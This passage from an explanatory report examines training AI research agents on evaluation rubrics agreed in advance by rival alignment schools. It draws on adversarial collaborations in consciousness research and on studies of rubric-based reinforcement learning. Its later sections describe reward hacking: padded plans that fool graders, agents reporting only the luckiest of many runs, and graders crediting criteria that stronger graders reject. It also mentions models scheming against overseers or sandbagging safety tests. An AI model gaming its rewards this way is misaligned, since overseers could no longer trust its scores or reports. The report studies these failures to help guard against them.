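# Training AI research agents on evaluation criteria agreed in advance by rival alignment schools

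## What is a jointly precommitted rubric, and why would anyone train research agents on one?

AI alignment is, broadly, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want and keep them from doing serious harm. Alignment researchers fall into schools, which are groups that share a view of what the problem is and what evidence would count as progress. A jointly precommitted rubric, or shared rubric, is a list of weighted criteria for judging alignment research, which rival schools agree on before the research exists. A developer could use scores from the rubric to train research agents, AI systems that propose ideas, run experiments and write up results with little human direction.

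In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a person or program gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The reward is easy to supply for a chess program because it can be based on whether the program won, but somebody has to decide how good an alignment paper is.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. On a crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's findings imply, has no clear evaluation criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks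 are still easy to judge. Anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if nobody can write down the rule. On others, human judgement is systematically wrong, and the Institute's researchers expect these tasks to produce errors that reviewers miss.

Alignment has many fuzzy tasks because researchers can't deploy a dangerous model to find out whether it will do something harmful. Someone trying to make a model more capable can train it, run a benchmark, adjust and repeat. Safety researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as behaviour in staged tests, signals from inside the model, and results from techniques tried on weaker systems. They then have to judge how far each result applies to the deployed model, with no benchmark for doing so.

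One way around this is to choose problems where success is easy to measure. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes agents working on a single problem, how to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. Each idea was scored by how much of the performance gap it closed. Anthropic chose this problem because it has one objective measure, and says that most alignment problems are much less neat. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) applied a similar approach to ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and used safety benchmarks for scoring. Neither approach covers questions where researchers can't agree on what a good answer would look like.

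### What the schools disagree about

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three ideals that all go by the name of alignment:

- **Task reliability.** A system is aligned if it does what we want it to do. Any shortfall from fully competent output is a degree of misalignment.
- **Social judiciousness.** A system is misaligned if its outputs, in the setting where people use it, create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable social trends. A recommender that maximises clicks exactly as its designers wished can still fail this one.
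- **Takeover avoidance.** A system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. The fear is of a future system that hides its objective until humans can no longer interfere.

Their main example of a conflict is hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods with confidence. Researchers who care about social judiciousness have reason to want less of it, because models may then spread less misinformation. Researchers who care about takeover avoidance may object to reducing it, because that makes the system more competent. A model that gets facts right more often may also understand its own situation better, and could use that understanding to scheme against its overseers or deliberately underperform in safety tests.

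Jha and colleagues argue that this trade-off exists but do not measure it. They list the rate at which hallucination fixes strengthen scheming-related abilities as an open research question. It looks like a good candidate for a crux, a question whose answer would change at least one side's mind. They also argue that because almost nobody wants an AI takeover, researchers who give the problem low priority must think it implausible, which is a belief about facts. This helps the case for shared tests. Schools also differ in method, with some treating speculation about future systems as unavoidable and others wanting evidence of harm from systems in use today.

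Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, which correspond roughly to takeover avoidance and social judiciousness. Co-authorship patterns can't establish that the two groups' aims conflict, and Jha and colleagues accept that some projects, such as filtering dangerous or biased material out of training data, could serve several ideals at once. A shared rubric needs this kind of overlap to have any content.

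Even researchers within a single school disagree enough to spoil a training signal. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced AI safety researchers score research proposals, then checked how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's. Before any discussion, preferences matched 53% of the time, which is about chance. After pairs of researchers had discussed their differences, agreement rose to 68%, counting only judgements they felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues also looked for the causes of disagreement in the transcripts. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. But 23% came from different expectations about the world, such as whether a technique would carry over to new settings, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty.

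All ten of those researchers did empirical safety work, so the study doesn't test whether rival schools agree, though it would be surprising if rivals agreed more. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful result. Raters scored arguments against a written rubric without seeing one another's scores, and later narrowed the vast majority of their large disagreements. However, they didn't have to negotiate the rubric with opponents.

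### Agreeing on the test first

Other sciences have a procedure for the negotiation, called adversarial collaboration. Holders of rival views agree on a test, and on what each outcome would mean, before they see the results. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) used it in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* to address a dispute in the psychology of reasoning. Both sides agreed on the experiments and ran them with the help of an arbiter. Psychologists have since used the method widely, and the largest such project, Cogitate, tests rival theories of consciousness against each other.

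*Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) says the crucial step is for each side to try to name results that would refute its theory or at least lower its confidence. McQueen and Müller warn that it is much harder to get a theorist to concede anything when no experiment can readily settle the dispute, and they could not find one philosophy journal article that applied a rigorous adversarial procedure to a purely theoretical dispute. Some of alignment is close to that case, because nobody can run the decisive experiment on a superhuman system that does not exist yet.

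Precommitment means fixing the criteria, and how everyone will interpret them, before the work to be judged exists. Its best-developed form is the registered report, in which a journal reviews a study's design and promises to publish the study whatever the result. *How can we make sound replication decisions?* explains that if a theory's supporters and opponents negotiate the design at that stage, the research team loses some of its freedom to choose the analysis that suits it, and the opponents lose some of their freedom to dismiss the evidence. The article also notes that deviations from detailed plans are very common, so a signed agreement doesn't guarantee that the plan will be followed.

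### Turning criteria into a reward

A rubric puts such an agreement into a form that training can use. Each criterion has a weight, and a grader decides whether the work meets it. The grader can be a person, but in practice it is a language model because there are thousands of attempts to score. In the simplest case, the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.

Some criteria describe faults, such as claiming more than the data support, and these carry negative weights. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, handle them by giving credit for each fault the work avoids:

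$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader judges that the criterion holds and 0 if not. For a fault, $g_k = 1$ means the work commits it. The result lies between 0 and 1. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives a different convention, which subtracts the weight of each fault committed, divides by the positive weights alone, and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. A blank page earns some credit under the first formula, because it commits no faults, but none under the second.

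In both versions, work that misses a critical criterion can make up the points on easier ones. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) also tried giving the grader the whole list and asking for one overall score. That seems a poor fit for a shared rubric, because the grader would then decide how to trade the criteria off, which is much of what the schools set out to negotiate.

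Rubric rewards have already improved research planning. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model at Meta to write research plans. Another model read published papers and extracted from each a research goal and ten criteria that a good plan should meet. A frozen copy of the planning model from before training graded the plans, and the reward was based on the fraction of the ten criteria each plan met. Human experts in machine learning preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the goals, and approved 84% of the extracted criteria. This is decent evidence that training on ten-item checklists can improve a model's research planning. It is weaker evidence about finished research, and no rival parties had to agree on the criteria.

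Goel and colleagues used a common algorithm that has the model attempt the same task several times and rewards each attempt according to how its score compares with the others. In any rubric used this way, a criterion that every attempt meets, or that none meets, adds the same amount to every score, so the model learns nothing from it.

### An example rubric

Suppose the takeover-avoidance and social-judiciousness schools agree on ten criteria of equal weight. The first eight concern form and procedure, and both schools accept them without much argument. The last two are crux criteria, one from each school. Suppose a research agent then submits a paper on a method for reducing hallucination in a medical chatbot.

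| | Criterion | Proposed by | Paper meets it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | States a threat model: what harm, from what source | Both | Yes |
| 2 | States a hypothesis and what result would count against it | Both | Yes |
| 3 | Compares the method with a published alternative | Both | Yes |
| 4 | Includes ablations (reruns with one component removed) | Both | Yes |
| 5 | Reports the spread of results over repeated runs | Both | Yes |
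| 6 | Tests models from at least two developers | Both | Yes |
| 7 | Releases code and data | Both | Yes |
| 8 | Names a specific way the conclusion could be wrong | Both | Yes |
| 9 | Tests whether the method strengthens abilities a model would need to deceive its overseers | Takeover avoidance | No |
| 10 | Tests whether harm falls among real users, including the groups worst affected | Social judiciousness | No |

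The paper scores 8 out of 10, or 0.8. A rougher paper with both crux tests but no released code or ablations would also score 0.8 and receive the same reward.

Criteria 9 and 10 require a test but deliberately leave the result open, because a criterion met only by finding "no increase in deceptive ability" would reward the agent for finding no increase. Alongside the rubric, the schools should agree on what each result would mean. For instance, the takeover-avoidance school might commit to dropping its objection to the method if a sufficiently sensitive test found no increase in deceptive ability.

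An eleventh criterion could carry a weight of −1 for claiming more than the experiments support. If the paper avoids this fault, it scores 9/11, or 0.82, under the formula from Mahmoud and colleagues, and stays at 0.80 under the subtracting version. If it commits the fault, it scores 0.73 under the formula from Mahmoud and colleagues and 0.70 under the subtracting version.

### The case for the scheme

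Having rival schools agree on the rubric in advance avoids the problems with two alternatives. If one school writes the rubric alone, the others have no reason to care about the scores. If a mixed panel judges each paper afterwards, its members can adjust their standards to fit the result, and no panel is going to read thousands of training attempts. A school that agreed to criterion 9 can't reject it as the wrong test after an unwelcome result. The Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania makes the same case for human science, arguing that agreed methods limit scholars' ability to rig a test in their own favour or dismiss a surprising result.

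The agent also benefits from a fixed target. If the standard drifted during training, a rising score could mean better work or more lenient grading, and it would be hard to tell which. Scoring each criterion separately lets each school see how the agent is doing on the part it cares about most.

The comparison with human science is weakest once training starts. An adversarial collaboration applies its criteria to a handful of studies, run by people who want to know the answer. A rubric used as a reward has to keep measuring quality over thousands of attempts by a system that training rewards for higher scores, however it gets them. Under Goodhart's law, a measure that people use as a target tends to stop tracking what they chose it to measure. Models trained on fixed rubrics have gamed them, raising their scores without improving the quality the scores stand for.

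Nobody appears to have built the whole scheme. The closest adversarial work is *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (2026), in which language-model agents represent rival theories, propose experiments on which the theories' predictions differ, and register those predictions before seeing the results. The experiments are simulated using data from a known cognitive model, and the agents are not trained on rubric scores. Goel and colleagues used rubric rewards but did not involve rival schools. The two automated alignment projects had working research agents, but scored them on benchmarks that opposing schools had not negotiated.

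## What happened when rival scientists fixed their criteria in advance?

Since the 1980s, rival scientists have tried the first half of this scheme, agreeing on criteria in advance. Their experience helps show whether rivals can write shared criteria at all, and whether people still abide by them when they dislike the outcome. We can learn little from it about whether AI systems would game such criteria, because nobody trained an AI system on them.

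Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had published conflicting findings on whether people try harder to reach goals they helped to set than goals assigned to them. With Edwin Locke as mediator, they designed a series of experiments together and published them in 1988. Much of the conflict came from differences in procedure. Latham's experimenters had explained why the assigned goal was reasonable, while Erez's had more or less just announced it. Hertwig and Kahneman still disagreed about what their shared data meant after their 2001 study with Mellers, but the study produced guidelines that later collaborations have followed.

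### How Cogitate set up its test

Cogitate tested two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, whose leading proponent is Stanislas Dehaene, a person becomes conscious of something when a brain-wide network abruptly amplifies the information and broadcasts it. Dehaene calls this burst of activity "ignition". The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is especially important in this network. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself as a whole. Its proponents think the right kind of network lies mainly at the back of the brain.

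The project began in early 2018, when a small group met in Seattle to map where the theories disagreed. The three project leaders then spent several months with the theorists settling the experiments, sample sizes and exclusion rules, according to *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023). The theorists endorsed the predictions, and the protocol spelled out which results would support, challenge or refute each theory.

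Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. They write that theory-neutral teams conducted all the research. That is slightly too strong, because Melanie Boly appears in the contributor list on ARC-COGITATE's web page of the same title both as a proponent of IIT and as a principal investigator at one of the sites that recorded from patients.

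The 256 participants saw faces, objects, letters and invented letter-like shapes ("false fonts") for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each, while looking out for a few specified targets. The teams scanned 120 people with fMRI, which is good at showing where brain activity occurs, and 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which is good at showing when. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. These electrodes show precisely where and when activity occurs, but only where surgeons happened to put them.

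Ferrante and colleagues tested where and when each theory's proponents expect its mechanism to appear in the brain. They considered the cores of the theories, the mathematics of IIT and the computational model behind workspace theory, too difficult to test directly. They acknowledged that a theorist could respond to a bad result by changing the proposed biology and keeping the core.

| Question | IIT's prediction | Workspace theory's prediction |
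|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold what a person sees? | Mostly at the back; adding prefrontal activity should not improve the reading | In the prefrontal cortex as well |
| How does it keep the experience going? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture does | Short prefrontal bursts when the picture appears and when it vanishes |
| Which areas work together? | Areas at the back stay in synchrony throughout | Prefrontal and specialised visual areas synchronise briefly |

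The consortium weighted the predictions by how central each was to its theory and how well the instruments could test it. It treated the prediction about location as non-critical for IIT because IIT concerns the information a network has for itself, while the test measures the information an outside observer can read from the network.

### One pass rule in full

To find out whether a brain region holds some piece of information, analysts train a classifier, a program that guesses from the activity there what the person was looking at. If it beats chance, the information is present. For the question of location, a theory passed if two conditions held in the region it cared about:

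- the classifier could tell the categories apart for at least one pairing (faces from objects, or letters from false fonts), and
- it could tell which way the item was facing for at least one of the four categories.

With $C$ for success on a category pairing and $O$ for success on orientation, the rule is:

$$\text{pass} = (C_{\text{face/object}} \lor C_{\text{letter/false font}}) \land (O_{\text{face}} \lor O_{\text{object}} \lor O_{\text{letter}} \lor O_{\text{false font}})$$

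Any weaker result counted as a failure. To rule out effects of the task, the category classifier also had to work when trained on trials where the category did not matter to the participant and tested on trials where it did, or the reverse.

Results from the back of the brain easily met the criteria. In the prefrontal cortex, electrode recordings distinguished faces from objects with about 70% accuracy, against 50% by chance, which met the condition for category. But neither the electrodes nor the fMRI analysis detected orientation there. MEG did, with about 35% accuracy against a chance level of 33%, but the signal may have leaked from regions further back.

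By the rule above, that looks like a failure for workspace theory, or at best a pass that depends on one doubtful measurement. But in their discussion, Ferrante and colleagues describe their approach as lenient, and say that evidence for any tested feature, such as "decoding of category or orientation", was enough to rule out failure. The rule says "and" where the discussion says "or", and whether workspace theory passes may depend on which wording applies. Two graders relying on different sentences in the same paper could mark the criterion differently. If this can happen in a project that spent years on its wording, anyone writing a shared rubric should expect it too.

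### What passed and what failed

IIT narrowly met the agreed criteria on how the brain maintains an experience. Of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain, 25 showed activity that lasted as long as the picture was on the screen. Among the electrodes that responded selectively to faces, only 8 of 53 behaved as IIT predicted. Information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, even when the face stayed on the screen for 1.5 seconds. IIT still passed because the criteria required the pattern in at least one feature of the experience.

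Workspace theory did worse here. Many prefrontal electrodes responded when a picture appeared, but none of the 655 showed the predicted two bursts, one when the picture appeared and another when it disappeared. The analysis could detect this pattern, since it found it in 10 electrodes in visual areas. Ferrante and colleagues call the prefrontal result the most substantial challenge to workspace theory.

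Neither theory's prediction about which brain areas work together passed the agreed test. IIT's proponents predicted sustained, high-frequency synchrony between early visual areas and areas specialised for faces or objects. The observed synchrony was brief and at low frequencies, which the consortium considers the most direct challenge to IIT. The agreed measure also found no support for the link that workspace theory predicts between visual and prefrontal areas. A second measure, which the analysts tried as an exploratory check, did find this link in the predicted time window, but it still went against IIT. Workspace theory's result on this question therefore depends on whether the reader accepts only the agreed measure.

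IIT's proponents correctly predicted that adding prefrontal activity to the classifier would not improve its accuracy. But this result did little to distinguish the two theories, because workspace theorists expected it too. In their view, the prefrontal cortex passes information on without adding any.

### How each side read the outcome

The consortium declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. It gave each side space to publish its own interpretation alongside the results, following the guidelines from Mellers and colleagues.

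Boly, Christof Koch and Tononi, writing for IIT, said the results supported the theory's overall claim that the back of the brain is sufficient for consciousness. They counted the predictions about location and duration as successes. They accepted that the synchrony prediction had failed, but thought the likely reason was poor coverage, with only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also suggested that the prediction might have been for the wrong frequency range.

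IIT's proponents claimed credit when the location prediction came true, even though the consortium had declared it non-critical and a failure would have done the theory little damage. The parties had agreed more carefully on how much a failure would count against a theory than on how much a success would support it. An alignment school could exploit the same gap in a shared rubric by agreeing to a criterion it regards as unimportant and then citing high scores on it.

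The IIT group also objected that the analysts had departed from the registered plan for the synchrony analysis. The plan called for electrodes that were active in all three specified time windows, but the analysts accepted electrodes active in any of them. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge relaxing the requirement because there were so few electrodes, and report that a stricter selection gave similar results. Even so, the departure gave the IIT group, which lost on this test, a respectable reason to discount it.

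Dehaene read the same data as confirming that the prefrontal cortex ignites when a picture appears, even if the picture is irrelevant to the task. He accepted that some results challenged his theory but did not think the challenges insurmountable. He suggested that the burst at the end was missing because participants may have noticed each picture and then thought about something else before it vanished, leaving the workspace nothing to update. He also argued that the experiment was an easy test for IIT, since any physiologist would expect visual areas to stay active while a picture is on the screen, and that it did not test IIT's mathematics.

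The protocol signed by Dehaene and the other theorists assumed that people would experience each picture for as long as it was visible. But its wording also left him some room for interpretation. In one place it predicts a burst at the end only if the person consciously detects the picture's disappearance, and in another it predicts ignition at the start and "possibly also during stimulus offset". A rubric with hedges like these will have criteria that nobody can clearly fail.

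A later reply from the workspace side, *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace…'*, objects that every picture in the study was clearly visible, so the study could not test the theory's central predictions, which concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. This is true, but the theorists knew it when they signed. Melloni and colleagues had assigned that comparison to a second experiment, in which people play an absorbing video game and miss some of the faces and objects that appear behind it.

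In reply to Dehaene's main defence, the consortium argued that a picture's disappearance clearly changes what a person experiences, so the workspace should have registered it somehow. The same prefrontal sites had responded strongly when the picture appeared, so weak signals are an unlikely explanation for the lack of response when it disappeared. More generally, the consortium argued that a theory can survive a failed prediction by changing its details, but that this has a drawback, because there was usually a reason for the original details.

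This is mixed evidence for a shared rubric. Nobody claimed that the tests were a trick or that the other side had invented them. Both camps publicly acknowledged a specific failed prediction under their own names, which scientific opponents rarely get each other to do. But the agreement couldn't settle how much each failure mattered, and both camps kept roughly the same beliefs as before.

Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, partly blame the choice of measurements. Several other theories of consciousness share the predictions that Cogitate tested, so a failed prediction counts against all of them and a successful one favours none in particular. To distinguish two theories, a test has to measure something about which they make opposing predictions, not something that only one of them addresses. The crux criteria in a rubric have to meet the same requirement.

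Participants seem to find the process bearable. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. Personal conflicts were generally minor, and the main drawback was extra work at the start. These scholars had all agreed to work with an opponent, so the finding may not extend to those who would refuse.

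### What changed between the agreement and the test

The Cogitate consortium registered changes to its 2018 criteria after pilot studies in 2019 and again while the laboratories were testing their equipment, then locked the files before data collection began. The locked version fixed the experiments, the predictions and the meaning of each outcome, but left open many details of the analysis.

To settle the details of the analysis fairly, the consortium split the data. Melloni and colleagues had planned to tune the analysis on one half and test it on the other, but the analysts used one third for tuning and two thirds for testing. The fMRI data came from 35 people for tuning and 73 for testing, and the MEG data from 32 and 65. The analysts added the tuned methods to the registration before running them on the larger portion.

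They did not split the electrode data, because patients with implanted electrodes are rare and the pandemic had made them harder to recruit. This is a weakness, since much of the most informative evidence on duration and synchrony came from those patients.

The consortium did not settle even the boundaries of the brain regions until June 2022. By its account, the literature in 2018 had no precise definition of the regions relevant to either theory, and this vagueness had let researchers interpret findings however suited them. A first list of regions, drawn up in 2021, proved too coarse, so the theorists supplied finer ones that December. When the consortium approved the final version, it had seen initial results from the tuning data but not from the data reserved for the test.

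These changes don't look like cheating, since they were public and the theorists had input on matters concerning their theories. But they show how much a document written in advance can leave undecided. Changing criteria after people have seen the work to be judged is a harder problem, which Cogitate mostly avoided by splitting its data.

### Predictions with probabilities attached

The Intrepid consortium is running a similar contest between IIT and two theories in which the brain perceives by constantly predicting its input. These are active inference, which Karl Friston leads, and Cyriel Pennartz's neurorepresentationalism. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (Abbatecola, 't Hart and colleagues, 2026) describes three of the consortium's experiments. Each eye has a blind spot where it receives no light signal, and less of the visual cortex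 corresponds to that patch. Participants judge distances, areas and curved motion near or across the blind spot.

IIT implies that the space there may seem smaller. Active inference implies less precise judgements but no distortion. Neurorepresentationalism allows for little or no distortion, or perhaps a modest one, which the protocol defines as one that reaches a modestly significant p-value. Abbatecola and colleagues also simulated the data each theory predicts, which makes it harder to reinterpret a prediction later. Both laboratories and all three theory leaders must agree to any change to the protocol.

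Another paper from the same project, *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (2025), describes two problems with requiring every theory to make a prediction for every experiment. Some theories yield predictions only with extra assumptions, so their proponents have little confidence in those predictions. Rivals looking for a test that suits everyone can also compromise on one that is peripheral to their theories. Alignment schools would run the same risk, because the criteria they agree on most readily may be the ones they care least about.

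Intrepid plans to deal with differences in confidence through Bayesian scoring, an approach known as Bayesian adversarial collaboration. The basic idea is that each theory's proponents state how probable they consider each outcome. When the data $D$ arrive, the odds between theories $A$ and $B$ change like this:

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)}$$

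Suppose theory $A$ gives a 90% chance that space near the blind spot seems to shrink, and theory $B$ gives 30%. If it does shrink, the odds move towards $A$ by a factor of 3. If it doesn't, they move towards $B$ by a factor of 7, because $A$ gave that outcome a 10% chance and $B$ gave it 70%. Had the probabilities been 55% and 50%, neither outcome would move the odds by more than about a tenth, and everyone could have known before running the experiment that the result would be uninformative.

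This fills the gap that IIT's proponents exploited, since the numbers fix how much credit a theory gains from a success as well as how much it loses from a failure. Ferrante and colleagues themselves say that the field urgently needs a formal way to combine evidence across predictions and instruments. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2026), a follow-up to Cogitate in animals, takes a smaller step by setting thresholds in advance. It treats odds of ten to one as strong evidence that an effect is present or absent, but somebody still has to decide what the effect means for each theory.

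Alignment schools could attach probabilities to their crux criteria in the same way. But the scores depend on schools reporting their probabilities honestly, and a school that wants to protect its position can always give probabilities close to 50%.

### The same method applied to AI risk

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the adversarial collaboration closest in subject to alignment. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, and a later version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

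The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments), put it at 0.12%. Participants on both sides worked together to find cruxes, meaning questions that would have an answer by 2030 and whose answers would change somebody's estimate for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

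Neither group moved much towards the other. The researchers calculated that resolving one of the strongest cruxes would, on average, close the gap by about one percentage point out of twenty. The groups were closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within a thousand years. The sceptics said 30% and the concerned group 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing and what happens in the long run, which an experiment this decade is unlikely to settle.

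This study was small, and it asked people to forecast a catastrophe rather than judge research. Two schools could disagree sharply about the risk of extinction and still agree that an experiment was well designed. But the result weakens the case for the crux criteria, which are supposed to make a shared rubric more than a checklist of good habits. Intelligent people spent weeks looking for questions that would change their minds, and the ones they found were expected to change them only slightly.

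### When no experiment is available

Some alignment disputes lack even a weak crux. McQueen and Müller wrote their 2026 template for such disputes and set a lower bar for success, requiring only that one side concede something specific. For example, a philosopher might admit that an argument needs a premise nobody has defended but still believe its conclusion.

By this standard Cogitate did rather well, since Boly, Koch and Tononi conceded that their synchrony prediction had failed. The standard also suits alignment better than waiting for a school to give up its whole view. It would be awkward to turn into a reward, though, because a concession comes from a particular person who has thought about a particular argument, and a grader scoring thousands of attempts can only guess whether that person would concede. McQueen and Müller's procedure is designed for human opponents and provides no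 evidence that a model could stand in for one.

### Who supplies the result

In Cogitate and Intrepid, the agreed criteria bound the people who interpreted the results, and those people didn't control the results themselves. Dehaene could argue about why none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the pattern he had predicted, but he couldn't change what they showed. The forecasters also had no control over what METR would find.

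A research agent chooses the question, experiment, analysis and wording of the work that is evaluated against the criteria. It doesn't control how an experiment turns out, but it may decide how many experiments to run and which ones to report.

An agent that can run many studies can pass a reasonable-looking criterion by luck. Suppose the criterion requires a statistically significant effect in at least one of four independent conditions, each with a 5% chance of showing one by luck. A study with no real effect then passes about 19% of the time. An agent that tries 100 independent variations of that study and reports the best will pass more than 99% of the time.

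Human researchers can do this too, and Cogitate had defences against it. The theories' proponents did not run the analysis, and for fMRI and MEG the people who did tested their methods on data they hadn't used for tuning. An agent in training, however, does its own analysis, and every criterion it meets raises its reward.

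## What happens when a model is trained on a fixed rubric?

Models trained on rubric scores usually improve at first. If training goes on long enough, the scores can keep rising after their work has stopped getting better, or even while it gets worse. The evidence comes from studies of rubric-based reinforcement learning, mostly on medical and science questions and research plans. No rival parties negotiated the criteria in these studies, so they don't show whether an agreed rubric would remain a better measure of quality during training.

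### Meta's research planner

The most encouraging case is also the closest to alignment research: the research planner that Goel and colleagues trained on criteria taken from published papers. To avoid paying experts to write thousands of exercises, they automated each step:

1. A language model reads a paper and picks out up to three insights that are new to it. For each one, it describes the problem the researchers faced, drafts 15 criteria that a good plan should meet, and summarises the paper's own solution.
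2. A second model cuts the 15 criteria to 10 and keeps the best exercise from each paper.
3. The planning model sees the problem but not the criteria, and writes eight plans.
4. A frozen copy of the planning model grades each plan, with the criteria and the paper's solution in front of it. For each criterion, it lists any breaches of seven general guidelines, such as being specific, having no overlooked flaws and not wasting effort. The plan meets the criterion only if the grader finds no breach.
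5. Training makes the plans that scored above the group's average more likely.

One exercise is to propose a way to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. About half of its criteria repeat requirements stated in the question, such as full automation, and the rest cover things the question doesn't mention, such as a rule for when to stop revising.

The grader is no more capable than the planner, but its job is easier because checking a plan against a list takes less skill than writing the plan. The general guidelines also matter. Removing them in tests on a smaller model reduced the share of criteria its plans met from 29.7% to 19.8%, according to a stronger grader. Some of that drop is to be expected if the stronger grader was still checking plans against the guidelines.

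The 70% preference for the trained model's plans and the 84% approval of the criteria come from 25 machine learning experts, who compared plans on 100 problems. Three experts judged each problem and had 45 minutes for each comparison, for a total of 225 hours. When all three agreed, they preferred the trained model's plan on 31 problems and the other plan on 2.

The trained model won 77% of comparisons on meeting the stated requirements and 73% on soundness. It won only 44% on whether it was clear how to carry out the plan and 36% on feasibility. Training had made the plans more thorough and more complicated. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts could only guess which would lead to better research.

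### The word limit and the stopping point

In early experiments, the plans grew much longer during training. A longer plan is more likely to touch on each criterion, and language-model graders tend to favour long text anyway. Goel and colleagues therefore let the model reason for as long as it liked but limited the final plan to 750 words:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{criteria met}}{\text{total criteria}} - \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the plan is too long or wrongly formatted}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

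An 800-word plan that met all ten criteria would score 0.

The researchers also had to decide when to stop training. A stronger model graded the plans during training too, but its scores weren't used in the reward. After about step 120, the training grader's scores kept rising, but the stronger grader's scores began to diverge from them. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which the researchers think may have led the training grader to score them too highly. The training grader also rated the plans as increasingly efficient, while the stronger grader rated them as less efficient over time, in line with the experts' view of feasibility.

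The researchers chose the version from step 100, so the experts never saw plans from later versions. The experts' verdict supports rubric training with a word limit and an additional grader to show when to stop. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a developer leaves the training running.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) follow up this work in *PaperGym* and criticise its data. They had a language model judge whether each criterion could be inferred from the research question alone. It judged that 31% of the criteria in Meta's machine learning data could be, as could 34% in Meta's data from preprints across the quantitative sciences. A planner can meet such criteria by paraphrasing the question. Including them isn't always a mistake, because a plan should respect the constraints stated in the question, but they make some of the reward very easy to earn.

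PaperGym takes its questions from each paper's aims and background, and its reference answers from the methods and experiments. This reduces the figure to under 4%. Its training uses the rubric twice. First, a copy of the model that can see the criteria guides the learning model word by word, and then the rubric score serves as the reward. This training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average on five benchmarks from 33.7 to 38.6, compared with 35.9 for rubric rewards alone. Language models did all the judging, so PaperGym has no equivalent of Meta's expert study.

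### When the grader makes mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how far a model's score can differ from the score better graders would give. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. Some runs used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and others a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against the same criteria but did not affect the reward. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader agreed on 92% in both subjects.

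The researchers then asked how much of what the model had just learned was real. Every 25 training steps, they found the criteria that the training grader now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel members reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

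If the grader newly credits 100 criteria of equal weight and all three panel members reject 39 of them, the rate is 39%.

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rises from 39% to 65% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

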